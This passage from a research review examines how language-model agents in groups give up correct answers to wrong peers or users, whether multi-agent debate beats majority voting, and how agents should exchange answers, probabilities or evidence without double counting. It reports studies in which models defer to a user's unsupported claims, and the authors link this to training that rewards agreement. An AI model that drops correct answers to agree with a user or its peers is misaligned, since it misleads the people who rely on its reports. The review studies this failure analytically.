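Whether a model gives up its answer also depends on who disagrees with it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the peers were unlabeled, 16.7% when they were labeled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labeled as members of another group.

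| Grouping | Peers in the model's group | Peers in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary "Group Blue" and "Group Green" | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The increase for the model's own family and the decrease for humans were not statistically significant. People show the same pattern much more strongly. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, 58% of people's answers followed a wrong majority when it belonged to their own group, 32% when there were no group labels, and 8% when it didn't belong to their group.

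A model might have some reason to think AI assistants are better than people at a given task, but a group's colour is no evidence about a science question. The preference based on model family is the opposite of what it should be. Kim and colleagues found that related models tend to share mistakes, so their agreement should count for less.

In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut yielding to about 5%. Soffer and colleagues found that an ally could make a language model yield more. Yielding rose to 21.4% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the correct ally came from the other group. Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Yielding to unlabelled peers fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant on average.

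### Traces of the dropped answer

When a model gives in to disagreement, it may have stopped computing its original answer, or it may still be computing that answer without outputting it. To find out which, Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the internals of four open-weight models. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model must first work out that the country is Spain. Nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. Three scripted peers then say that the answer is Rome.

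Ni and Zou read the model's internal state as it began its second answer, using the Jacobian lens to estimate which words that state inclines the model to produce. They measured how often the original intermediate step ranked among the top 100 words, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000, and subtracted how often an unrelated control did, so a score of 0 means no difference. They repeated the test with the model's first answer hidden from it.

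| Model | Yielded | Score when it yielded | Yielded, first answer hidden | Score when it yielded, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

So models that say "Rome" may still represent "Spain", even when they can't see that they once answered "Madrid". (This example is only an illustration, and in three of the four models no agent yielded on questions about capitals.) Hiding the first answer also made Qwen3.5-4B yield on 89% of questions instead of 8%, so a developer who removes an agent's earlier answers from its prompt may make the agent much easier to sway.

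A model that yields may not secretly believe its first answer. It may work out the intermediate step behind that answer again from the question without relying on that step, and models that yielded also represented the step behind their peers' answer. To test whether the original step still mattered, Ni and Zou artificially strengthened it. At the most effective strength, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened a control. It had no such effect in the other two models.

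A low score is even harder to interpret, because scores can fall without any persuasion. When a coordinator ordered the models to give a particular answer whatever they believed, the scores fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and almost to zero in the other three. Internal readings can therefore show that a stated consensus hides a conflicting computation, but they can't establish that a consensus is sincere. When three copies of a model debated, voting on internal readings after the first exchange was also no more accurate than voting on stated answers in any of the four models.

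### Evidence, approval or the text itself

Giving up a correct answer can be reasonable. Hussain and Nielbo's models got only 9.4% of SimpleQA questions right on their own. If a model with that record can't tell which of its answers are correct, it should usually defer to four peers who agree, even though it will give up some correct answers along with many wrong ones. Shapira and colleagues found that frontier models respond to the apparent quality of evidence. The models followed a wrong claim more often as the stated accuracy of its source increased, and when the user and a more trustworthy source suggested different wrong answers, they followed the source more often than the user.

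But small models, at least, often change their beliefs by an unreasonable amount. When Hu and Qu's models switched to a wrong answer asserted in the prompt, its probability rose on average from 0.06 to about 0.85, while the correct answer had started at 0.90. Taken at face value, these averages mean that the assertion multiplied the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one by at least 85. To justify that shift, a source choosing among four options would have to be right about 97% of the time, assuming its mistakes were spread evenly. Two of the models gave up 97% of their correct answers when shown the bare assertion, and still gave up 52% when the prompt described it as an unrelated random string.

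Training may also have taught models to agree. People and automated raters tend to prefer responses that affirm the user's view, so training on their ratings can reward agreement even when the user is wrong. This would explain why Shapira and colleagues' models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. The models yielded about equally often when only a private grader would see the answer, which is evidence against the idea that they were seeking the user's approval in the moment. But training could still have given them a general habit of agreeing, regardless of who sees the answer.

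The habit of yielding is hard to separate from useful updating. Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 of the billions of weights in two small open models, choosing weights that contributed to yielding to users. The models then yielded less, and their other abilities barely changed, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. A model that yields less doesn't necessarily follow Bayes' rule more closely. *BASIL* (2025) compared models' probabilities with the correct posteriors and found that when models had been giving new evidence too little weight, pressure to agree usually made them more accurate, because yielding partly offset that error.

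Sensitivity to repeated text explains the least. A single assertion was enough to influence Hu and Qu's models, repeating it weakened the effect, and asserting an option that didn't exist did little. So the models respond to possible answers rather than to repeated text. The best single explanation is that they treat almost any stated answer as evidence and often give it far too much weight when they can't check it.

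Hussain and Nielbo's attempts to make models resist wrong peers fit this explanation. They tested five instructions that still required an immediate answer, and every one that significantly improved resistance also made models accept fewer corrections from peers who were right. The most effective, which asked the model to reflect, raised the share of correct answers kept on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of helpful corrections accepted by 15.3 points. Having models reason step by step before answering improved both rates in mathematics and the physical sciences, where they could often work out the answer themselves. They kept 77.9% of their correct answers there instead of 70.7%, and accepted 72.5% of corrections instead of 62.9%. On subjects that mostly test recall, reasoning made no significant difference to either rate.

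## Does debate make a group of agents more accurate than a vote?

Most experiments on harmful revision use scripted peers, which often assert an answer without defending it. In multi-agent debate, the peers are real models that give reasons, so an agent may see good arguments as well as bad assertions. The agents read each other's responses and revise their own over several rounds, and then the system usually takes a majority vote.

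A debate therefore ends in a vote that the system could have taken before the discussion. To show that discussion helps, a debate has to be more accurate than a vote over independent answers that uses the same amount of compute. Five agents that debate for two rounds write 15 answers, including their first five, and use more compute to read one another's, so the fair comparison is a vote over 15 or more independent answers. Researchers often compare debate only with a vote over the agents' first answers, which uses much less compute. Some also have agents revise alone for the same number of rounds, as a control.

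### Five agents on seven benchmarks

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model answer questions from seven benchmarks. These covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense (two benchmarks) and judgements about which AI responses people prefer. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | One agent | Vote on first answers | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 3 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds |
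|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.721 | 0.769 | 0.738 | 0.711 | 0.705 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620 | 0.724 | 0.693 | 0.679 | 0.676 |

The vote was more accurate than debate, although it used a third as many answers as the two-round debate and a sixth as many as the five-round one. Longer debates were less accurate than shorter ones. Debate was still less accurate than the vote when each agent saw only some of the other agents' responses, or when a central agent merged the responses.

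With Qwen, the vote's whole lead over debate comes from two benchmarks. On arithmetic, the vote got 99% right and the two-round debate 76%, below a single agent's 81%. On school mathematics, the vote got 94% and the debate 89%. On the other five benchmarks, the two-round debate was slightly ahead, averaging 70.3% to the vote's 69.1%. With Llama, the vote had the higher average even on those five, 66.1% to 64.7%. These results give little reason to use debate instead of a vote, though they don't show that debate is worse on every kind of question.

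### Why counting answers changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent keeps a count of support for every possible answer. An agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count, and the agent gives the answer with that probability. In each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent it hears give that answer, including itself.

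Suppose an agent has a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It then hears answers from five agents whose average belief is also 0.6. On average, three of the five answers are right, which brings the tally to 6 and 4 and leaves the belief at 0.6. In a single debate, the agent may hear more or fewer right answers. If all five agents start with the same tally, the chances are as follows.

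| Right answers heard | Probability | New tally | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3 and 7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 8% | 4 and 6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23% | 5 and 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 35% | 6 and 4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 26% | 7 and 3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 8% | 8 and 2 | 0.8 |

Individual debates drift up or down, but the average over all of them stays at 0.6. This process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its current value.

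The group's vote can still get worse, because debate gradually removes the independence that makes a vote useful. Before the debate, the five agents answer independently, and their majority is right 68% of the time. After one round, they all share whichever belief those answers produced, and their majority is right 67% of the time, averaged over the six cases in the table. If they eventually all gave the same answer, their vote would be right 60% of the time, the same as a single agent.

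The tally also grows from 5 to 30 over five rounds, which makes each agent's belief harder to change, even though no agent has learned anything new about the question.

The theorem assumes that each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it listens to. That holds for copies of one model that all hear each other. It fails for a strong agent among weak ones, because the strong agent's belief will tend to fall while theirs rises. Even then, Choi and colleagues prove that a measure of the whole group's belief behaves like a martingale. More importantly, the theorem assumes that agents count answers and ignore reasons, so it can't show that arguments are useless. The evidence that arguments did little comes from the experiments, where individual agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.

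### How debate could beat a vote

Any change that gives right answers more weight than wrong ones breaks the martingale. Choi and colleagues kept agents closer to the previous round's majority, which raised Qwen's average to at most 0.763, below the vote's 0.769. Other researchers have proposed more ambitious changes.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, weight answers by confidence. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer rises if agents are more confident, on average, when they are right than when they are wrong. In the example above, if every right answer counted double, the expected belief would rise from 0.60 to 0.68 in one round. If agents were instead more confident when wrong, and every wrong answer counted double, it would fall to 0.51.

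Language models don't reliably meet this condition without training. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for right answers, for confidence that matched their accuracy, and for making good use of other agents' stated confidence. They also tried a simpler method that needs no training. The system generates ten initial answers and keeps five that include as many different answers as possible, which makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer. The averages below cover six benchmarks.

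| Model | Vote on five answers | Plain debate | Diverse start | Trained confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.743 | 0.703 | 0.749 | 0.755 | 0.760 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.685 | 0.667 | 0.695 | 0.709 | 0.708 |

These debates beat the vote by up to 2.5 percentage points, but the comparison favours them. A debate with a diverse start uses about 30 answers, while the vote uses five. Training also gave the debating models extra practice at answering correctly, while the vote used untrained models. When Zhu and colleagues gave models a diverse start and trained them to pick the best answer with no reward for confidence, the averages were 0.740 and 0.700, so confidence itself seems to add one or two points. But a system with informative confidence could also use it to weight a vote on the first answers, without a debate, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test that.

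The theory behind starting with diverse answers is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes something close to its conclusion, that debates which begin with more distinct answers succeed at least as often as those with fewer. In ordinary debates, the correlation between initial diversity and the gain from debate was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add criticism to the tally model. After reading its peers, an agent also adds its own judgement of their reasoning to its tally. Let δ be the amount by which this judgement favours the right answer beyond what the agent already believed. The expected gain in belief is then

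δ / (size of the new tally).

Suppose an agent with a tally of 3 and 2 adds two points of its own, of which 1.6 go to the right answer on average. At its existing belief of 0.6, that answer would have received only 1.2, so δ is 0.4. With five answers from peers, the new tally is 12, and the expected belief rises by 0.4/12, or about 0.03. In the next round the same δ adds only 0.02, because the tally has grown. The agents' answers also become more correlated. Together these effects would explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse.

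Liu and colleagues tried to raise δ by training models on pairs of their own conflicting solutions to mathematics problems and rewarding them for reaching the right answer after reading both. Five copies of each model then debated for one round on four sets of competition-style problems. For the trained Qwen3-8B, a vote on the first answers had an average accuracy of 56.7%, and debate raised this to 61.6%. When the same model was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning instead, its accuracy fell from 54.2% to 53.6% after debate. The two smaller models trained on conflicting solutions gained 1.7 and 3.5 percentage points from debate.

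This is good evidence that models can learn to debate, but a larger vote did better. A vote among copies of the trained Qwen3-8B averaged 65.0%, using 32 answers per question on three of the problem sets and four on the other. This comparison didn't use equal compute either, since the debate used ten answers per question. A vote over about ten to fifteen answers would have shown whether debate beats voting when both use similar compute.

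A 2025 theorem by Hu, Tan and colleagues gives conditions under which debate beats a vote. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) discuss it alongside the martingale result in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. The theorem treats each response as evidence about an underlying idea and assumes responses are independent once that idea is fixed. It also requires at least one initial response that fits the truth better than it fits any rival idea. Agents that update by Bayes' rule can then amplify that response even if most agents started out wrong.

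For example, suppose two agents say B without giving a reason, and each such answer is 1.5 times as likely if B is right. A third agent says A and gives a derivation that would be ten times as likely to appear if A is right. From even odds, the three responses together favour A by 10 to 2.25, a probability of 0.82, while a vote picks B. A response can provide that much evidence by giving a reason the other agents can check. But the theorem does not cover whether real models recognise such a response when they read it, and they often give a bare assertion far too much weight.

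Yoa and colleagues compared ordinary debate with voting on three mathematics benchmarks, using two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. A vote over seven answers was more accurate than a debate among three agents in four of the six combinations of model and benchmark and tied in one, while using less than half as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write). Debate did better only with GPT-4.1 mini on the hardest problems, where it got 86.4% right and the vote got 84.7%.

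### Second attempts without peers

A vote on first answers can also be too weak a baseline for judging debate. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a model answer and then revise twice, either alone or after reading each other's reasoning. On GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, debating copies of Qwen2.5-7B got 58.8% right. At least one of the ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of the problems, so no vote on those answers could have scored higher than that.

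But copies that revised alone got 61.0% right, so the improvement came from trying again. The prompt had limited first answers to four lines, which probably made them less accurate. When the copies read solutions to unrelated problems instead of their peers' solutions, they got 63.2% right, so irrelevant text helped this model more than relevant discussion did.

Debate scored below solo revision in all six combinations of three models and two benchmarks, and the difference was statistically significant in four. Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The gap was largest for Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard, where debaters got 20.7% right and agents revising alone got 48.3%. In 100 cases, this model's solo revisers ended with the right answer and its debaters didn't. In 96 of those cases, at least one of the ten debaters had started with the right answer, and in 56, a majority had.

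### Corrected and collapsed majorities

The change in accuracy after a debate shows only the difference between how many majorities the debate corrected and how many it ruined. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, counted both. They call a change from a correct majority to a wrong one a collapse, and the reverse a correction. In one example, three copies of GLM-4.6 debated 200 questions, and six collapses and five corrections lowered the majority's accuracy from 76.0% to 75.5%.

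Debate looks much better in their larger test. In 6,525 debates among copies of four small open models, debate corrected the first-round vote 804 times and turned a correct majority wrong 251 times, a net gain in accuracy of 8.5 percentage points. Phi-4-mini lost 10.2% of its correct majorities, Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.5% and Qwen3-4B lost 5.1%. Stronger models lost fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2.2%, even though its agents revised their answers about as often as Llama's, and GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash lost one correct majority each in 200 debates.

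Part of debate's advantage here comes from the fact that a vote among three agents can tie. When all three answered differently, Li and colleagues broke the tie alphabetically, but in a follow-up with reasoning models they counted it as undecided. In that follow-up, three copies of gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort got 69.2% of 2,000 questions right by vote and 73.3% after debate, a gain of 81 questions. Corrections exceeded collapses by only 35, so the other 46 were a net gain from tied questions. A vote over more answers would also break many ties.

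Ties also explain most of the difference between debating and revising alone in this study. Across 12 settings, solo revisers were 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debaters when ties counted as wrong. When ties instead received partial credit, equal to the chance that a random pick among the tied answers would be right, solo revisers ranged from 1.6 points less accurate to 0.4 points more accurate.

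Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found a smaller advantage. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds. Their final majority answer was more accurate than a vote on their first answers by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B. They describe this vote as matched for computation, but it used only the three first answers. All three agents also gave the same wrong answer more often after debating than after revising alone, by 3.1, 3.6 and 7.4 points for Qwen, Gemma and Llama.

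A lone dissenter seldom persuaded the other two agents. When a group started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, whether or not that answer was right. This is often sensible, because two agents who agree are more likely to be right than the one who disagrees. But in those cases a vote would have given the same answer without a debate, and it would have kept a record of the dissent.

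### Agreement grows faster than accuracy

Among Batra and colleagues' initially divided groups, 94% to 99% of those that debated were unanimous after twelve rounds, compared with about 36% of those whose members revised alone. By the formula for the effective number of reports, three debaters' answers were then equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent answers, and three solo revisers' answers to between 1.7 and 2.1.

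Debate can produce more agreement but less accuracy than having agents revise their answers alone. On Bertalanič and Fortuna's hard multiple-choice questions, an average of 90% of the debating Qwen agents gave the most common answer, compared with 82% of those revising alone. Yet the debaters' vote was right 60.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the solo revisers. Anyone who used the size of the majority as a measure of confidence would have trusted the less accurate group more.

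The agents' stated confidence, however, was hardly higher after debate than after solo revision, partly because it had almost no room to rise. Before any discussion on GSM-Hard, 78% to 96% of confidence scores, depending on the model, were already 100 out of 100. In the most extreme case, Ministral's debaters reported 98% confidence on average on GSM-Hard, but individually they were right 14% of the time.

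Debate made confidence less informative. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen agents with correct answers were 4.2 points more confident than those with wrong answers when agents revised alone, but only 1.4 points more confident after debate. The gap was smaller after debate in all six combinations of model and benchmark. So the false consensus in these debates is mainly growing agreement among agents that were overconfident from the start. Weighting the final vote by stated confidence would do little to correct it.

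### Which questions are worth debating

Debate might be safe if a system can check answers, for example by running a program or a proof checker, because the system can then protect right answers from bad arguments. Choi and colleagues simulated a perfect checker by letting agents keep any right answer they reached. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 0.705 to 0.829, well above the vote's score.

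But a system with such a checker needs only one right answer, not a majority, so its accuracy depends on the share of questions that at least one agent gets right. On GSM-Hard, debate raised that share from 39.7% to 64.5% for Qwen, and solo revision raised it to 70.3%. Solo revision also beat debate on this measure for the other two models. Where answers are checkable, untrained agents may do better to make more independent attempts. The case for debate is stronger when no program can check the answer but a reader can check the reasoning, as in a mathematical argument, and when the models have learned to check it, as Liu and colleagues trained theirs to do.

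When neither answers nor reasons are easy to check, as with obscure facts or matters of judgement, an agent has little evidence except how many others disagree. A vote already uses that information, and it also shows how divided the agents were. For open-ended writing, a majority vote may be impossible because no two answers match. When Choi and colleagues tried debate on summaries of news articles, a score based on overlap with human-written summaries rose only from 0.276 for the best single agent to 0.283 after three rounds.

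A developer can also save debate for questions where a single agent is unsure. In Yoa and colleagues' system, a lead agent answers alone and stops if it gave the words of its answer high enough probabilities. Otherwise it consults one critic, then one supporter and, if it is still unsure, an expert. On the three mathematics benchmarks, this matched or beat the seven-answer vote for both models, by at most 2.2 points, while using 15% to 25% as many tokens. Zhu and colleagues found that debate tended to help more on subjects where the model was less accurate. None of these studies tested debate among the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at recognising a sound argument.

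Nearly all of these debates were between copies of one model given the same question and no other information. These agents can catch each other's reasoning errors but have no new facts to share, and a vote over independent attempts can correct many of the same errors with less computation. Debate can do more than a vote when each agent holds a fact that the others lack, because every first answer may then be wrong and a vote cannot combine the facts.

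## Should agents send each other answers, probabilities or evidence?

Agents can send each other their answers, their probabilities or the evidence itself. Suppose agent A has a yes report from a source that is right 70% of the time. It tells B and C, who have no other evidence, and they both tell D. If they pass on answers, D receives "yes" twice. If they pass on probabilities, D receives 0.7 twice. Either way, if D treats the two messages as independent, it moves from even odds to 49:9, a probability of 0.845, although there is only one report. If B and C forward the report itself and name its source, D can see that it has received the same report twice and stay at 0.7.

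Engineers call this kind of double counting "data incest." *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) describes it among agents that see only each other's actions, so it can happen even when no agent shares a probability.

| Message | What the receiver can infer | How the receiver can count it twice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Which option the sender thinks most likely | A copied answer looks like a new vote |
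| Probability | How strong all the sender's evidence is, but not which part is new | Evidence that both agents already had comes back as if it were new |
| Evidence | Whatever it can work out from the facts, including in combination with its own | The same fact arrives by two routes without a source, or in different words |

### Sending only what is new

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes an experiment in which three agents monitor a machine. All three see the same inspection result, which is right 75% of the time, and each has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. Suppose the inspection indicates a fault, but all three sensors indicate that the machine is fine. Each agent starts from even odds, raises the odds of a fault to 3:1 because of the inspection, and multiplies them by 3/7 because of its own sensor. Each therefore reports odds of 9:7, a probability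 of 0.56.

Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 2.1:1, a probability of 0.68, but this counts the inspection three times. Counting it once gives 3 × (3/7)³, or about 0.24:1, a probability of 0.19. Although each agent thinks a fault is slightly more likely than not, together they have good evidence that there isn't one.

Multiplicative pooling counts the inspection once if it uses the odds after the inspection as the prior. Chu and Shen tried this correction with two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. With the 75% inspection, it improved the average logarithmic score from −0.638 to −0.398. Always answering one half would score −0.693, so counting the inspection three times lost most of the benefit of the evidence.

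The correction only works if someone knows what the agents have in common. An agent can avoid the problem by sending the likelihood ratio of its own new evidence, here 3:7, and the receiver multiplies its current odds by that ratio. A posterior combines that evidence with everything the sender has received, including messages from the receiver. Two agents that keep multiplying their own odds by each other's can turn one 70% report into a probability of 0.97 within three rounds. With likelihood ratios, the agent with the report would send 7:3 once and 1:1 from then on, because it had learned nothing more, and both would stay at 0.7.

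Judea Pearl worked on the same problem in 1982, for networks of processors that update each other's beliefs. His paper *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* explains that two processors can end up in an endless loop if a stronger belief in a disease raises the expectation of a symptom, which in turn strengthens the belief in the disease. In his design, a processor sends a likelihood message up to its neighbour, then divides that message out of the belief the neighbour sends back. If the network is a tree, every processor reaches the correct probability in a single pass.

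Double counting is harder to prevent when information can travel in loops. A later method, the channel filter, keeps a running record of what each pair of agents have already told each other. According to *Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021), it gives exact results only if data can't return to its sender through other agents and some further conditions hold. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) notes that when there are several routes between two agents, they have to track the pedigree of every piece of information. So likelihood ratios are safer to send than posteriors, but they still need labels. If B and C both forwarded A's 7:3 ratio to D, D would count it twice unless the messages were labeled with its evidence root.

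An agent that finds nothing may also have evidence to send. *Split the Labor* (2026) treats the silence of an informed source as evidence against a claim. If a source would mention a claim 60% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9, or 4:9. A system that pools only positive findings omits this evidence.

### Three bits and three messages

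Probabilities can tell a receiver much more than answers do, even when nobody mentions a fact. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, prove this with a puzzle called chained parity. In a version with three rounds, there are three hidden bits, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third, and Bob sees the second. The probability that a claim is true is

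p = 0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

Both agents know this formula, but neither can work out p alone. Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. Then p is 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10, or 0.45, so the better answer is no.

| Speaker | If they exchange probabilities | If they exchange answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.70. She knows b₁, and the terms that contain b₂ average out to zero | Yes |
| Bob | 0.55. He infers from 0.70 that b₁ is +1, and he knows b₂ | Yes, because 0.55 is above one half |
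| Alice | 0.45. She infers from 0.55 that b₂ is −1, and she knows b₃ | Yes. Bob would also have said yes at 0.85, so she has learned nothing and still believes 0.70 |

Agents that send each other probabilities reach the belief that the three bits together support. If they send answers instead, they keep repeating the first bit, and more rounds wouldn't help. Their decision is then wrong whenever b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1, which happens a quarter of the time.

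These wrong decisions are all close calls, where p is 0.45 or 0.55, so they lower the share of correct answers only from 72.5% to 70%. The difference is larger if the probability itself matters. Alice's expected Brier score is 0.21 after her first message. It ends at 0.21 if they exchange answers, but at 0.1775 if they exchange probabilities.

Each announcement here reveals a fact that the speaker never states, as in the dialogues behind the agreement theorems. This works because both agents know the formula, and the weights give every history a different number, so Bob's 0.55 encodes his bit. Agents with real evidence seldom know each other's situation this well.

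### Reports that lean on the last speaker

The code also breaks if the numbers are off. Shi and colleagues describe a distorted report r as

r = 0.5 + c(p − 0.5) + λ(q − 0.5),

where p is the probability the speaker should give and q is what the previous speaker said. A c above 1 makes the speaker overconfident. A λ above 0 means that the speaker anchors on the previous report and leans to the same side, whatever its own evidence.

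After Alice says 0.70, Bob should say 0.55. If he gives his own evidence slightly too much weight (c = 1.2) and anchors a little on her answer (λ = 0.3), he says 0.62. Alice knows that his true probability must be 0.55 or 0.85, so she can still tell that he means 0.55. But if he gives his own evidence too little weight (c = 0.8) and anchors heavily on her answer (λ = 0.9), he says 0.72, which is closer to 0.85. If Alice assumes he meant 0.85, she infers the wrong bit and ends up at 0.95, when the evidence supports 0.45. With these weights, overconfidence alone can't cause this mistake, because it would push Bob's reports above 1 first.

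The repair trains a small program on earlier conversations whose outcomes are known. The program predicts the outcome from the speaker's raw report and the previous speaker's corrected report, and the system sends that prediction in place of the raw report. If the claim was true in 55% of the cases where Alice said 0.70 and Bob said 0.72, the system sends 0.55. The corrected reports are then conversation-calibrated, the property that Collina and colleagues use in place of a common prior.

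Correcting Bob's reports without looking at Alice's would fix overconfidence but not anchoring. Shi and colleagues confirmed this with small neural networks they had trained to solve mazes together. When they distorted the networks' messages in both ways, a correction based on both reports recovered nearly all the lost performance.

### Mazes with language models

Four language models then attempted the same mazes: GPT-5, the older GPT-4.1-mini, and two small versions of GPT-5.4 (mini and nano). Each maze was a six-by-six grid with one solution. Two copies of a model each saw a different half of the cells, exchanged messages for four rounds and then made one move together. A wrong move ended the attempt.

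For three of the four models, exchanging stated probabilities worked about as well as exchanging proposed moves, or worse. For GPT-4.1-mini, it worked only slightly better. Correcting the probabilities using records from 100 other mazes at least doubled every model's success rate after four rounds, compared with the raw probabilities.

Some of this gain has little to do with communication. The mazes run from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues also tried a crude rule that replaced any report favouring up or left with 50% for down and 50% for right. This rule did about as well as the learned correction for GPT-5.4-nano and only slightly worse for GPT-5, so the evidence that calibration itself helps language models is weak.

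A developer can also estimate a model's probabilities by running it ten times and counting how often it gives each answer. This worked better than using the model's stated probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini, but not for GPT-5.4-nano, whose runs agreed with each other more often than their accuracy justified.

Shi and colleagues passed each agent's full response, including its reasoning, to the other agent. Surprisingly, the two models they tested solved almost no mazes this way, though GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it saw the whole map. Each agent's half of the map is only 18 cells, so a message listing them would have given the receiver the whole maze. The result is evidence against letting models write freely to each other in a hurry (they were told in the prompt that their moves were timed), but not against sending facts.

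### Facts that matter only together

Even perfect probabilities can be useless. In another of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and a second agent knows which one arrived. Whatever each agent sees, it gives a 50% chance that the connectors match, just like the agents who each saw one coin. Likelihood ratios don't help either, because each agent's ratio is 1:1. The agents can settle the question by naming the connectors.

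Chu and Shen tested a longer version in which the product also had to meet the order's capacity and temperature requirements. Both Qwen models worked out their individual probabilities exactly, but the corrected pool gave the right answer in only 44 of 60 cases. When a program passed the specifications themselves to a model, the model got all 60 right.

The sender must also know which facts to pass on. In a third task, one agent had an error code and another had a manual that listed up to 64 codes, and they could exchange at most 64 tokens. When a program sent as much of the manual as would fit, the final answer was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the first agent began by naming its code, the second could send the one relevant entry, and both Qwen models got all 100 right. A smaller model, Gemma 4 E4B, did no better with this approach because it left the code out of its message in 32 of 50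 cases.

### The fact that only one agent has

Agents in a real discussion have to notice for themselves which of their facts the others need. Psychologists have studied this since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile, a task in which the shared facts favour a wrong option and private facts reveal the right one. Human groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows and often choose the wrong option.

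Suppose four agents choose between options A and B. All of them know the same three facts in favour of A, and each also has one private fact in favour of B. Every fact has a likelihood ratio of 2:1. Each agent sees odds of 8:2 in favour of A, a probability of 0.8, so all four vote for A. But there are four facts for B and three for A, so the combined evidence favours B by 16:8, a probability of 0.67. Multiplying the agents' odds would give 256:1 for A, the wrong option, because it counts the shared facts' odds of 8:1 four times instead of once. Dividing out the three extra copies gives 256/8³, or the correct odds of 1:2.

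Language models have the same difficulty as people. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Yuxuan Li, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. Discussion helped but didn't reliably bring out the private facts. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time.

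Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) repeated the test with newer Claude models. Groups of four discussed a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted, in 400 episodes per model. Claude Mythos 5 groups chose the right option by majority about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, while single agents with all the facts scored near 100%. Since the models could weigh the evidence when they had all of it, the groups failed because of what the agents shared or how much weight they gave it.

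A second Anthropic test is evidence against making agents more trusting of each other. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener. The scouts' reports overlapped, so lies eventually contradicted honest reports. When the lying rate was set higher, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85.

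Making a model more sceptical in general would help with the lying scout but hurt in the hidden profile. Suppose an agent in the example above halves the weight (the logarithm of the likelihood ratio) of any fact that only one other agent reports. Its own fact still counts 2:1 for B, but the other three now count only √2:1 each. Multiplied together, the four facts give 5.7 for B against 8 for A, so the agent picks the wrong option even though it has heard every fact. Making it more trusting would fix this but also make it easier for the lying scout to mislead it.

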